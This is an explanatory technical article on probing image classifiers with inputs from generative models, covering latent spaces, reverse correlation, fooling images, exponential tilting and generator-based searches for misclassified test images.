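# Using generative image models to make test inputs for probing image classifiers

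## Classifiers, their internal representations and image generators

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". Training a classifier does not reveal what in a picture it responds to. To find out, researchers can feed it images chosen for the purpose and record the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. Image generators, the networks behind text-to-image services and synthetic faces, are a useful source of such images because they can produce realistic pictures that differ in ways a person can name, such as the same face ten years older or the same car on snow instead of tarmac. The generator is used only to supply pictures, and the weights of the classifier under test stay fixed throughout.

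### From pixels to class probabilities

ResNet-50 is a convenient example of an image classifier. It is one of the networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) describe in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Its training set, ImageNet, holds 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. To prepare a photograph of a fiddler crab on a beach for the network, software crops it to 224 by 224 pixels and stores a red, green and blue value for each pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

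The first layer slides 64 filters over this array in steps of two pixels. Each filter has a 7 × 7 patch of weights for each colour. At each position the network multiplies the values under the patch by the weights and adds up the products, so each filter produces a 112 × 112 grid of responses, called a channel. A pooling step then halves the grid's height and width by keeping the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Sixteen blocks of layers follow, grouped into four stages. Each block computes a correction to its input (the "residual" of the paper's title) and adds it to that input. Each stage has a coarser grid and more channels than the one before.

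| Point in ResNet-50 | Grid | Channels | Numbers in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input photograph | 224 × 224 | 3 | 150,528 |
| First layer | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 |
| Stage 1 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 |
| Stage 2 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 |
| Stage 3 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 200,704 |
| Stage 4 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 100,352 |
| After averaging | 1 × 1 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Class scores | – | – | 1,000 |

After the last stage the network averages each of the 2,048 channels over its grid. The final layer forms 1,000 weighted sums of those averages, one for each class. These sums are the class scores, also known as logits, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

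$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of class $i$, and $p_i$ is usually read as the probability that the network gives to that class. With three classes and scores of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If the second score rises from 2 to 4, the probability of the first class drops to 0.488, although its own score is still 4. The score is often a cleaner measure of how strongly a picture counts as a crab, because the probability also depends on the score of every other class.

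### What probing reads

A unit is a single number inside the classifier whose value depends on the image. The response at one grid position, the average of a channel and a class score are all units. A layer's representation of an image is the list of values that all its units take for that image. In ResNet-50, the representation after the averaging step is a list of 2,048 numbers.

Probing means feeding the classifier chosen inputs and measuring how its units respond. A researcher may measure a single unit, a whole layer or only the output. In *DiG-IN*, for example, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) generated images that raised or lowered the activation of one neuron, which earlier researchers had labelled a spurious cue for "fiddler crab", and the images linked the neuron to sand. Measuring a whole layer lets the researcher compare representations. If two different pictures produce nearly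 the same list of numbers, later layers can do little to tell them apart. For the output, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, subtract the highest probability among the other classes from the probability of the expected class, so a negative result marks a misclassification.

Probing a classifier with chosen inputs is different from training a linear probe, which is a small extra model that predicts a label from a network's activations. Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues (2024), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, trained linear probes to detect attributes such as smiling from the codes inside several image generators. A linear probe can show that information is present in such codes or activations, but it has to be trained on labelled examples. Probing with chosen inputs requires only a way to obtain the inputs.

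A sparse-autoencoder feature is a direction in a layer's activations. Researchers find these features by training a second network to rebuild the activations from a few active parts. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) found that several features of an aircraft classifier matched recognisable aircraft structures, but others responded to more than one thing or corresponded only roughly to a place in the image.

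### Generators and how they learn

A generator is a function $G$ that turns a latent code $z$, a list of numbers, into an image $G(z)$. The set of all such codes is the latent space. If $a(x)$ is the value of some unit in the classifier when the input is image $x$, then $a(G(z))$ is the value of that unit as a function of the code. Both networks are differentiable, which means that a small change in the input produces a change in the output whose slope software can calculate. The chain rule joins the two slopes:

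$$\nabla_z\, a(G(z)) = J_G(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_x\, a(x), \qquad x = G(z)$$

where $J_G$ is the table of slopes of every pixel with respect to every number in the code. The result is a recipe for altering the code so that the unit responds more strongly or more weakly. Three families of generator are in common use, and they differ in what their training rewards, as well as in realism and cost.

A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) set out in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, consists of an encoder and a decoder that learn together. The encoder maps an image $x$ to a small cloud of possible codes, the distribution $q(z|x)$. The decoder takes a code from that cloud and tries to rebuild the image. Training maximises

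$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The expectation rewards accurate reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises clouds that differ from a fixed prior distribution $p(z)$, typically a standard normal, which pulls the codes of all images towards the same region. Because the decoder must reconstruct the image from any code in its cloud, neighbouring codes tend to decode to similar pictures. After training, the decoder serves as the generator, turning codes drawn from the prior into new images.

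A generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, has no image to rebuild. Its generator turns random codes into pictures, and a second network, the discriminator $D$, outputs the probability that a picture came from the training data and not from the generator. The training goal is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

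Updates to $D$ raise this quantity by making $D$ better at telling real pictures from generated ones, and updates to $G$ lower it by making the generated pictures harder to tell apart from real ones. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the generator's pictures at the optimum follow exactly the distribution of the training data, and $D$ outputs one half for every picture. The proof does not cover actual networks, which have limited capacity. After training, only the generator is needed. A GAN has no encoder, so it has no built-in way to map a photograph back to a code.

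Latent diffusion models, the family to which the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion belongs, learn in two phases. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first train an autoencoder that shrinks an image to a smaller grid of numbers and discards detail that people barely notice. They then add random noise $\epsilon$ to such grids, at a strength $t$ that varies from a trace to near-total, and train a denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise. The training goal is to minimise

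$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|^2\,\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy grid and $\tau(y)$ is an encoding of the text prompt $y$. The text enters through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets each location in the grid draw on the parts of the prompt that matter for it. To make an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, removes some of the predicted noise at each of many steps, and passes the final grid through the autoencoder's decoder.

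### Why the sampler has to be deterministic

Whether a diffusion model counts as a function from code to image depends on how it takes those steps. At each one the sampler uses the predicted noise to estimate the clean grid, $\hat{z}_0$, and then moves to a slightly less noisy grid:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{z}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon_t$$

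The schedule $\alpha_t$ falls towards zero as the noise level rises, and $\epsilon_t$ is a fresh random draw. If $\sigma_t$ is above zero, two runs from the same starting noise produce different images. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) illustrates this with sets of faces generated from a shared latent. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) sets every $\sigma_t$ to zero, which requires no retraining. This removes the random term, so the image depends only on the starting noise and, in a text-to-image model, the encoded prompt. In the paper's samples, the starting noise determined most of the large-scale content even when the number of steps changed from 20 to 1,000.

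The whole chain is then one differentiable function, so a gradient can pass from a unit in the classifier, through the decoder and every denoising step, to the starting noise and the prompt encoding. Augustin and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion, adjusting the starting noise and a separate text encoding for each step. Because the chain's intermediate results don't fit in a graphics card's memory, they recomputed them as needed during the backward pass. With a stochastic sampler, every random draw would also have to be fixed, so the code would consist of one noise array per step instead of a single array.

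A deterministic sampler can also run approximately in reverse, from an image to starting noise. Song and colleagues used this to encode and reconstruct the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set. The mean squared error per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.014 with 10 steps to 0.0001 with 500.

Inversion means finding the latent code from which a generator reproduces a given photograph. According to the survey *GAN Inversion* (2021), a good code reproduces the photograph faithfully and makes the image easy to edit.

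### Structure in latent space

Researchers often call latent spaces semantically structured. This means that $G(z+\delta)$ looks much like $G(z)$ when $\delta$ is small, and that there are vectors $v$ for which $G(z+\lambda v)$ shows more of a single nameable attribute, such as age, as $\lambda$ grows. The effect should be the same for most starting codes, and pose, hair colour and background should not change. Such a vector is called a latent direction, and there are several methods for finding one. If glasses appear along a direction intended for age, the two attributes are entangled.

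*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) presents StyleGAN, a GAN that starts with a random code of 512 numbers in a space called Z. An eight-layer network maps this code to another 512 numbers in a space called W. Each layer of the image-making network converts the W code into "styles", which set the strength of that layer's channels. Styles at the coarsest layers control pose, face shape and glasses, while those at the finest layers mainly control colour and small-scale texture. StyleGAN also adds random noise at each layer, which changes details such as the placement of single hairs. An experimenter has to hold this noise fixed for the image to depend only on the code.

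In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) measured how closely each coordinate in the latent spaces of the successor model StyleGAN2 corresponds to a single attribute. They generated faces from 500,000 random codes, labelled them with attribute classifiers, and tested which coordinates predicted which of 31 attributes. Out of a maximum of 1, Z scored 0.31, W 0.54, and S, the space of individual style values, 0.75. A single coordinate of W usually changed several attributes, because it feeds every channel of a layer at once. At a resolution of 1024 × 1024, S has 9,088 coordinates, while W+, an intermediate option that gives each of the 18 layers its own W code, has 9,216. The scores cover only images of faces, and only attributes for which a classifier already existed.

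Karras and colleagues attribute the greater entanglement of Z to the fixed distribution that its codes must follow. The generated images also have to match the training data in how often each combination of attributes occurs. If the training set has no long-haired men, the mapping from Z to images must bend so that no code produces one, and the bending mixes hair length with sex. W has no prescribed distribution, so training can undo this bending. They argue that there is pressure to do so, since realistic images should be easier to make from a disentangled code.

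Their own measurements show that this pressure does not guarantee a tidy latent space. When they put a mapping network in front of a conventional GAN, the pictures came closer to the training data on a standard distance measure (4.87, down from 5.25). But in Z, a score for how poorly a flat boundary separates faces with and without an attribute rose from 10.78 to 170.29. Good pictures are therefore not evidence of a tidy latent space. Even W keeps some of the associations in its training data. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) reports that making a face older along StyleGAN's age direction also adds eyeglasses.

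The starting noise of a diffusion model is a weaker case. Song and colleagues show images whose content changes gradually as they interpolate between two starting noises, but they don't measure the effect. *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the noise encoding a real image allows accurate reconstruction but lacks high-level meaning, and that interpolating between two such codes does not produce semantically smooth changes. Badrinath and colleagues likewise found that linear probes performed poorly on diffusion codes. They explain that these codes are heavily noised images, whereas training forces a VAE or a GAN to build a representation. In a text-to-image model, it is usually easier to specify a change through the prompt than through the starting noise.

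The families also differ in how many numbers can be varied. ResNet-50's input has 150,528, and a StyleGAN code typically has 512, about 294 times fewer. All the images StyleGAN can generate with fixed noise inputs lie on a surface of at most 512 dimensions within the space of all pixel arrays. For faces of 64 × 64 pixels, Badrinath and colleagues used a GAN and a VAE with 512 numbers each and a diffusion model with 12,288, exactly as many as the image contains. Latent diffusion reduces that count by working on the autoencoder's smaller grid. Both kinds of diffusion model rely mainly on the denoising network, rather than a short code, to keep the results looking like photographs.

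## Why generated images can tell more than noise or optimised pixels

A classifier accepts any array of pixels of the right size, whether or not it looks like a photograph. Researchers probe classifiers with generated images, random noise, photographs from a dataset, and pixels that an optimiser has adjusted to increase a unit's activation. These four kinds of input support different conclusions.

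| Source of inputs | What it can show | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Which pixels raise or lower a response on average | Very many inputs | Units that detect objects may never respond |
| Optimised pixels | That some input, natural or not, excites the unit strongly | Gradients, or many trial inputs | The input may resemble nothing the classifier meets in use |
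| Photographs | How the unit behaves on real inputs | A suitable dataset | Objects and their usual surroundings appear together |
| Generated images | How the response changes when one nameable thing changes | A generator trained on suitable images | The generator adds associations and flaws of its own |

### Random noise and reverse correlation

Random noise requires the fewest assumptions about what a unit responds to. The usual way to use it is reverse correlation, a method from neuroscience. The experimenter presents many random patterns $x_i$, records the unit's response $s(x_i)$ to each, and averages the patterns with the responses as weights:

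$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i s(x_i)\,x_i}{\sum_i s(x_i)}$$

If a bright patch in one corner raises the response, patterns with a bright corner get more weight, and the corner comes out bright in the weighted average. For Gaussian white noise, in which every pixel varies independently, the expected average is proportional to the unit's mean gradient, which is how much the response changes on average, for each pixel, when that pixel gets slightly brighter.

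The case for noise is strongest when researchers know little in advance. Reverse correlation works on a black box because it needs neither weights nor gradients. It also requires no photographs and no guesses about which attributes matter. *What causes a neuron to spike?* (2003) describes white noise as a stimulus that naturally contains "every" signal. The paper also warns that in a living neuron one spike changes the chance of the next, which makes the average harder to interpret. An image classifier such as a ResNet processes each picture separately, so it does not have that problem.

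Borji and Lin (2019) tried the method on classifiers in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*. One of their networks correctly classified 99.2% of test images from MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They fed it a million noise images and averaged the ones it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise, and digit shapes began to appear with only 10,000 noise images. Matching each test digit to the most similar average gave 25.8% accuracy, against 10% by chance. The averages from a simpler classifier, logistic regression, did not look like digits but reached 47.6%, so a recognisable average is not necessarily more informative.

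The method did worse on photographs. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs, the averages of a million noise images did not resemble the classes. For ImageNet, Borji and Lin added some structure to the noise by building it from Gabor wavelets, which are small striped patches. Seven networks each classified a million of these images, and each left between 539 and 999 of the 1,000 classes empty, so those classes had no average to examine. The test was harsh because the networks had trained on images of 224 × 224 pixels and the noise images were only 32 × 32.

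Larger inputs need more noise images. If an image has $d$ values, each with a variance of 1, then chance alone gives the plain average of $N$ noise images a squared length of about $d/N$, so $N$ has to grow in proportion to $d$ to keep this error constant. ResNet-50's input has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, so 10,000 noise images become 1.9 million, even if the unit responds to noise just as strongly. Its response may be much weaker. If a unit for dog faces stays at zero for every noise image, its mean gradient over those images is also zero, and more noise images will not help.

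Adding realistic structure to the inputs reduces the number of images needed. Borji and Lin trained an autoencoder and a VAE on MNIST for only two passes through the data, just long enough for faint digits to appear in their output. About 100 of the resulting images were then enough to compute the averages. However, some of the digit shape in such an average comes from the faint digits already in the autoencoder's images.

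### Pixels optimised from noise

An optimiser starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the response, so it can find strong responses that random sampling would miss. The response to the final image is real, but the image is often unrecognisable.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) called such results fooling images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They mostly used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. It stores the highest-scoring image so far for each class, makes random changes to a stored image, and saves the new image for any class where it beats the stored one. In fewer than 50 generations, this produced unrecognisable images that an MNIST classifier with a 0.94% error rate classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence (softmax probability).

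The ImageNet classifier, a version of the 2012 network AlexNet, was harder to fool. When the algorithm changed pixels independently, median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although the images for 45 classes reached 99% or more. A second encoding used a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. Median confidence rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the level for natural images, but people still could not recognise most of the objects.

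The patterned images show why this is possible. The one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. A high class probability requires only features that separate the class from the other 999, so the rest of the object can be missing. Many images repeated the same element. When the researchers removed some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often fell slightly, so the repetition had been raising it. Fooling images therefore reveal which inputs are sufficient for a response, but not which features produce the response to an ordinary photograph.

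Gradient-based searches also tend to produce fine noise. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) attributes this noise to the gradient, which often has large high-frequency components, whereas natural images consist mainly of low frequencies. The paper's method optimises the image's Fourier coefficients, which give the strength of each spatial frequency, and applies a random shift, rotation or change of scale at every step. The resulting images for the "ladybug" unit showed red and black spots in all four networks tested. However, a plain Fourier transform only re-expresses the same pixels, and an ordinary gradient step on the coefficients changes the image in the same way as a step on the pixels, apart from the size of the change. The smoothing in the procedure as described therefore probably comes from the random transformations.

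Such remedies are hand-made image priors, which are rules a person has written about what pictures look like. A generator supplies a learned prior instead.

### The lawn mower on grass

A researcher can avoid unnatural inputs by running a dataset of photographs through the classifier and keeping those with the highest responses. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) lists three weaknesses of this approach. It requires images similar to the classifier's training data, which the researcher may not know. Many informative images will be missing from any dataset, because there are so many possible images. If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass excites a unit, the cause could be the mower, the grass or both.

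More photographs of the same kind do not settle the third point, because most mowers stand on grass. A dataset may include a few on tarmac, but those pictures will also differ in lighting, angle and model of mower. With a generator, a researcher can try to make four pictures that differ only in whether the ground is grass or tarmac and whether the mower is present. If the unit's response drops when tarmac replaces the grass under the mower and nothing else changes, the unit responds to the grass.

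Nguyen and colleagues used generated images differently. They searched a generator's codes for an image that strongly activates the "lawn mower" unit, and argued that if the image contains grass, researchers can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. This is weaker evidence than the four pictures, because a generator trained on photographs may add grass to any image of a mower. How much weaker depends on how the search weighs a strong response against a natural look.

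### The closest distribution to natural images

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a formal account of that trade-off. They treat the explanation of a unit as a probability distribution $q$ over images, and not as a single picture. The distribution should reach a target mean response $m$ while staying as close as possible to the distribution $p$ of natural images. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ over images drawn from $q$. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The problem is then

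$$\min_q \; D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_q[s(x)] \ge m$$

The solution multiplies the natural probability of each image by a factor that grows exponentially with the response:

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\beta s(x)}\big]$$

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. To see why it is optimal, take any other distribution $q$ and split its log-ratio to $p$ into two parts:

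$$\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \log\frac{q(x)}{q_\beta(x)} + \log\frac{q_\beta(x)}{p(x)} = \log\frac{q(x)}{q_\beta(x)} + \beta s(x) - \log Z(\beta)$$

Averaging over $q$ gives

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = D_{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s(x)] - \log Z(\beta)$$

A divergence is never negative, and $\mathbb{E}_q[s(x)]$ is at least $m$, so for any $\beta \ge 0$ every permitted distribution has a divergence from $p$ of at least $\beta m - \log Z(\beta)$. The tilted distribution $q_\beta$ reaches this lower bound if its mean response is $m$, and no other distribution does, because the first term is zero only when $q = q_\beta$. The mean response of $q_\beta$ rises with $\beta$ at a rate equal to the variance of $s$, so a simple one-dimensional search finds the right $\beta$. If natural images already reach the target on average, $\beta$ is zero and $q$ is $p$.

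#### A case with one dimension

Suppose an "image" is a single number $x$, $p$ is the standard normal distribution, $s(x) = x$, and the target mean is 2. Multiplying the bell curve $e^{-x^2/2}$ by $e^{\beta x}$ gives another bell curve of the same width, centred on $\beta$, so $\beta = 2$. Since $\log Z(\beta) = \beta^2/2$, the divergence is $2 \times 2 - 2 = 2$ nats.

The alternative is to discard everything below a cutoff. A cutoff of about 1.57 also gives a mean of 2, but with very different samples. Values above it make up 5.8% of the natural distribution, so each becomes about 17 times as probable as before, and the divergence is $\ln 17.3$, or about 2.85 nats.

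| Range of $x$ | Share after tilting | Share after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.57 | 33% | 0% |
| 1.57 to 2 | 17% | 61% |
| 2 to 3 | 34% | 37% |
| Above 3 | 16% | 2% |

The cutoff yields mostly inputs that barely qualify, and it is sensitive to the target mean. Raising the mean from 2 to 2.1 moves the cutoff to about 1.69, which removes 21% of the inputs kept before. The same change shifts the tilted distribution by only about 4% in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

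#### Where retrieval and regularised optimisation depart from it

Top-$k$ retrieval, which keeps the $k$ photographs with the highest responses, applies a cutoff of this kind to a finite collection. Replacing the cutoff with weights of $e^{\beta s}$ has limited benefit. As $\beta$ grows, nearly all the weight moves to the few photographs with the highest responses, and no weighting can raise the mean above the highest response in the collection. Among 50,000 draws from a standard normal, for instance, the largest is typically about 4.2, so weighting them cannot produce a mean of 5.

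Regularised optimisation looks for the single image that maximises $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $R$ penalises features that are rare in natural images, such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. This image is the peak of the distribution proportional to $e^{s(x) - \lambda R(x)}$. The penalty takes the place of the natural distribution, so the result depends partly on the designer's choice of penalty.

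Even with a perfect penalty, the search would find only the distribution's peak. In the one-dimensional case, it would return the number 2 without showing the spread around it. In high dimensions, the peak can be very different from a typical sample. The probability density of a vector of 512 standard normal numbers is highest at zero, but the vector's length is nearly always close to $\sqrt{512}$, or about 22.6. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound that implies the chance of a length below half that is under $10^{-31}$.

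Their analysis also covers text-to-image models. A search that varies only the prompt can reach only the distributions that prompts produce. By the identity above, any of these that meets the target is worse than the tilted distribution by at least $D_{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)$. The gap may be small for a unit that corresponds to "goldfish" and large for one that responds to a texture with no name. Zhou and colleagues also built a diffusion sampler designed to sample directly from the tilted distribution.

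#### The toy experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested the account on points in a plane, where they could compute everything. Their $p$ consists of four equal round clusters centred on $(\pm 2, \pm 2)$, each with standard deviation 0.8. The score depends only on a point's direction from the origin. It is 0 towards the upper right and rises to 8 towards the lower left, with a mean of 4 under $p$. They adjusted a cutoff and a tilt to reach the same mean score, then compared the results.

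| Mean score | Method | Distance from $p$ | Shift when the target rises by 0.08 | Share within 0.05 above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cutoff | 0.203 | 0.0168 | 1.03% |
| 5 | Tilt | 0.150 | 0.0126 | 1.01% |
| 6 | Cutoff | 0.418 | 0.0319 | 1.40% |
| 6 | Tilt | 0.314 | 0.0147 | 1.04% |
| 7 | Cutoff | 0.620 | 0.0346 | 1.86% |
| 7 | Tilt | 0.510 | 0.0187 | 0.83% |

Distances and shifts are total variation distances. The last column counts only points above the cutoff. Tilting stayed 18% to 26% closer to $p$ and moved less when the target changed. The bunching just above the cutoff was negligible at a target of 5 and clear at 7. The proof already shows that tilting gives a smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence. The experiment adds the size of the effect in one example, measured by total variation distance.

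A second toy experiment compared ways of drawing samples, and regularised optimisation ended up far from $p$. Its penalty was minus the vertical coordinate, which pushes points upwards regardless of where the clusters are, so the result is weak evidence about penalties designed for photographs.

#### The lawn mower again

The formula also shows that grass in a single generated image is not enough to tell whether the unit responds to grass. Suppose that 90% of natural mower pictures contain grass. If the unit ignores grass, the factor $e^{\beta s}$ is the same with and without it, so 90% of the mower pictures in the tilted distribution will contain grass too. If grass adds an amount $g$ to the response, the tilt multiplies the odds of grass by $e^{\beta g}$. With $\beta g = 1$, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to about 24 to 1, or 96%. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher would have to compare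 how often grass appears with and without the tilt, or change the grass directly.

### When photographs are the better guide

Closeness to natural images is only a proxy for what a person can learn from a set of pictures. Two studies led from the University of Tübingen directly measured what people learned, and synthetic images did not beat photographs in either. Both studies used Inception V1, an ImageNet classifier, and synthetic images made with a popular method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017, which optimises an image under hand-made regularisers, without a generator.

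Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants reference images that excited a channel very strongly or very weakly. The participants then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and tried to pick the one that excited the channel strongly. In the first experiment, 10 participants were right 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images, compared with 50% for guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

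A second experiment, with 23 people, replicated the result, with 91% against 72%. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, the figures were 73% and about 65%. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing channels whose synthetic images looked especially clear made no significant difference.

Photographs had an advantage in this task because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to cover natural inputs. But participants choosing between two whole photographs could succeed by matching the general scene, without distinguishing a mower from the grass around it.

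Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that does require it. They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. One copy had the square where it reduced the channel's response most, and the other had it where it left the response highest. Participants chose the copy they thought produced the higher response. The study recruited 323 people online and showed each of them only one kind of reference image.

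Accuracy was 67% with synthetic images, between 66% and 67% with photographs and the other kinds of reference, and 60% with no references. Only the no-reference result differed significantly from the rest. Choosing the copy whose main object was less covered gave 63%. If synthetic images isolated the cause of a response in a way people could use, this task should have shown it. However, the square had a fixed size and shape, so it could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. Accuracy also varied a good deal between channels.

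#### Do the results apply to images from a generator?

These findings may not fully apply to images made with a learned prior. Borowski and colleagues leave open whether other visualisation methods would do as badly. In the 2021 study, participants with synthetic references agreed relatively little with one another, and Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people use natural images more consistently because such images are familiar. Images made with a learned prior look more like photographs, so unfamiliarity should be less of a problem.

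There is also reason to expect little improvement. One group in the 2021 study saw photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most. These references were realistic and pointed to the relevant feature, but they helped no more than ordinary photographs did. A later blinded study by Zhou and colleagues does not settle the question either. Raters gave images from the diffusion sampler higher marks for clarity than those from two other synthetic methods, but the comparison included no photographs, and nobody had to predict a response.

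The two Tübingen studies also test how well people can guess a unit's behaviour from example images. A researcher who generates images of the same mower on grass and on tarmac can measure the classifier's response to each instead of guessing. The studies' results are therefore a good reason to look first at the photographs that excite a unit most strongly, and to include them as a comparison whenever someone claims that generated images help people understand the unit. These results are a much weaker objection to using generated images as test inputs.

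### What a natural-image prior can hide

Zhou and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior may favour natural-looking explanations and miss evidence that the model uses but that does not look natural. This is because, in their formula, $q_\beta(x)$ is zero wherever $p(x)$ is zero, however strong the response. Where $p(x)$ is tiny but not zero, a stronger response can compensate, but an image that is $e^{100}$ times less probable than another under $p$ needs a value of $\beta s$ that is 100 higher to be equally likely under $q_\beta$.

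Fooling images fall in this region. A unit may respond most strongly to a fine checkerboard pattern, but a good generator will hardly ever draw one, so the tilted distribution will consist of ordinary pictures that excite the unit moderately. A researcher could then describe the unit plausibly but incompletely. Running an unrestricted pixel search alongside the generator exposes what the generated images miss. If optimised pixels drive the unit to 60 and the best generated image reaches only 15, most of the unit's range lies outside what the generator can show. That may hardly matter for a classifier that receives only ordinary photographs, but an attacker who can alter the pixels is not limited to natural-looking images.

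## Choosing a generator and deciding how widely to sample it

The choice of generator limits which classifier responses an experiment can find. The researcher then has to decide how far to stray from the generator's most typical images, which are clean but look much alike. Straying further adds variety but also produces more failed images.

### Training data and encoders

A generator trained on the classifier's own dataset produces images that match the classifier's training images in resolution, framing and subject. It also learns the same associations, such as mowers with grass. A general text-to-image model is trained on many more combinations of objects and settings and can be prompted for a mower on tarmac, but its images may differ from the classifier's usual inputs in both style and content.

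Fine-tuning a general model is a compromise that can suit some tasks badly. Maryam and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for five epochs on each of their datasets, using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights. A digit classifier recognised 87 of the first 100 handwritten digits from the fine-tuned model, compared with 99 each for a small VAE and a small GAN. The lower score may be because Stable Diffusion was originally trained on colour images.

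In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) chose a different generator for each task. For ImageNet classes, they used a model trained on ImageNet. For faces, they used a public model trained on the face dataset CelebA. Newer designs existed, but they chose the public model so that others could reproduce the work and because tuning their own might have introduced a bias. For street scenes, they used Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on road images, with maps that fix the layout of each scene. Another option is to train a generator together with the classifier under test.

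An encoder is useful when the experiment starts from real photographs. A VAE has one, so the researcher can begin with a test image whose label is known. A GAN or a text-to-image model usually starts from a random code, so the only evidence for the label is the class or prompt the researcher requested. Inversion can find a code for a photograph, but this extra step may distort the image.

### SINVAD and the search for mistakes

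*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) searches a VAE's latent space for images that change a classifier's answer. It encodes a test image, adds random noise to make a population of codes, and runs a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best codes. A code is acceptable only if the classifier puts its decoded image in a different class from the original image. The search ranks acceptable codes by how close they are to the original code, so it ends just across the decision boundary.

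Kang and colleagues searched for an image with a given score for how unusual the classifier's activations were. Searches over pixels and over the VAE's codes both reached the target score, but the pixel search produced something like television static, while the code search produced a recognisable digit. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, a longer study of the method, reports that the VAE's space agrees well with people's judgement of what looks realistic. A realistic image can still have an ambiguous label, however. A person could read one of the boundary images in the 2020 paper as either a 4 or a 9, so a classifier that changes its answer on such an image has not clearly made a mistake.

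### A benchmark of three generator families

Kang and colleagues worked with VAEs and small images. Maryam and colleagues later ran a single search procedure with VAEs, GANs and diffusion models, which makes the families easier to compare. For each starting code, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw the image, and discard the code if the classifier already gets it wrong.
2. Make 25 altered copies of the code by adding random noise, $z' = z + \delta\epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the step size.
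3. Draw their images and compute the fitness of each.
4. Stop if any fitness is negative. Otherwise keep the 10 codes with the lowest values.
5. Make 15 new codes, each by joining the first part of one surviving code to the last part of another and adding noise. Clamp every number to the range seen in the generator's training.
6. Double $\delta$ if the best fitness has not changed, or else reset it, and return to step 3, up to 250 times.

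The fitness is the probability of the expected class minus the highest probability of any other class. An image of a 9 that gets 0.7 for "9" and 0.2 for "4" has a fitness of 0.5. As the two probabilities get closer, the fitness falls towards zero, which guides the search before any misclassification occurs. SINVAD's fitness doesn't provide this guidance because it gives the same infinite score to every image whose predicted class hasn't changed.

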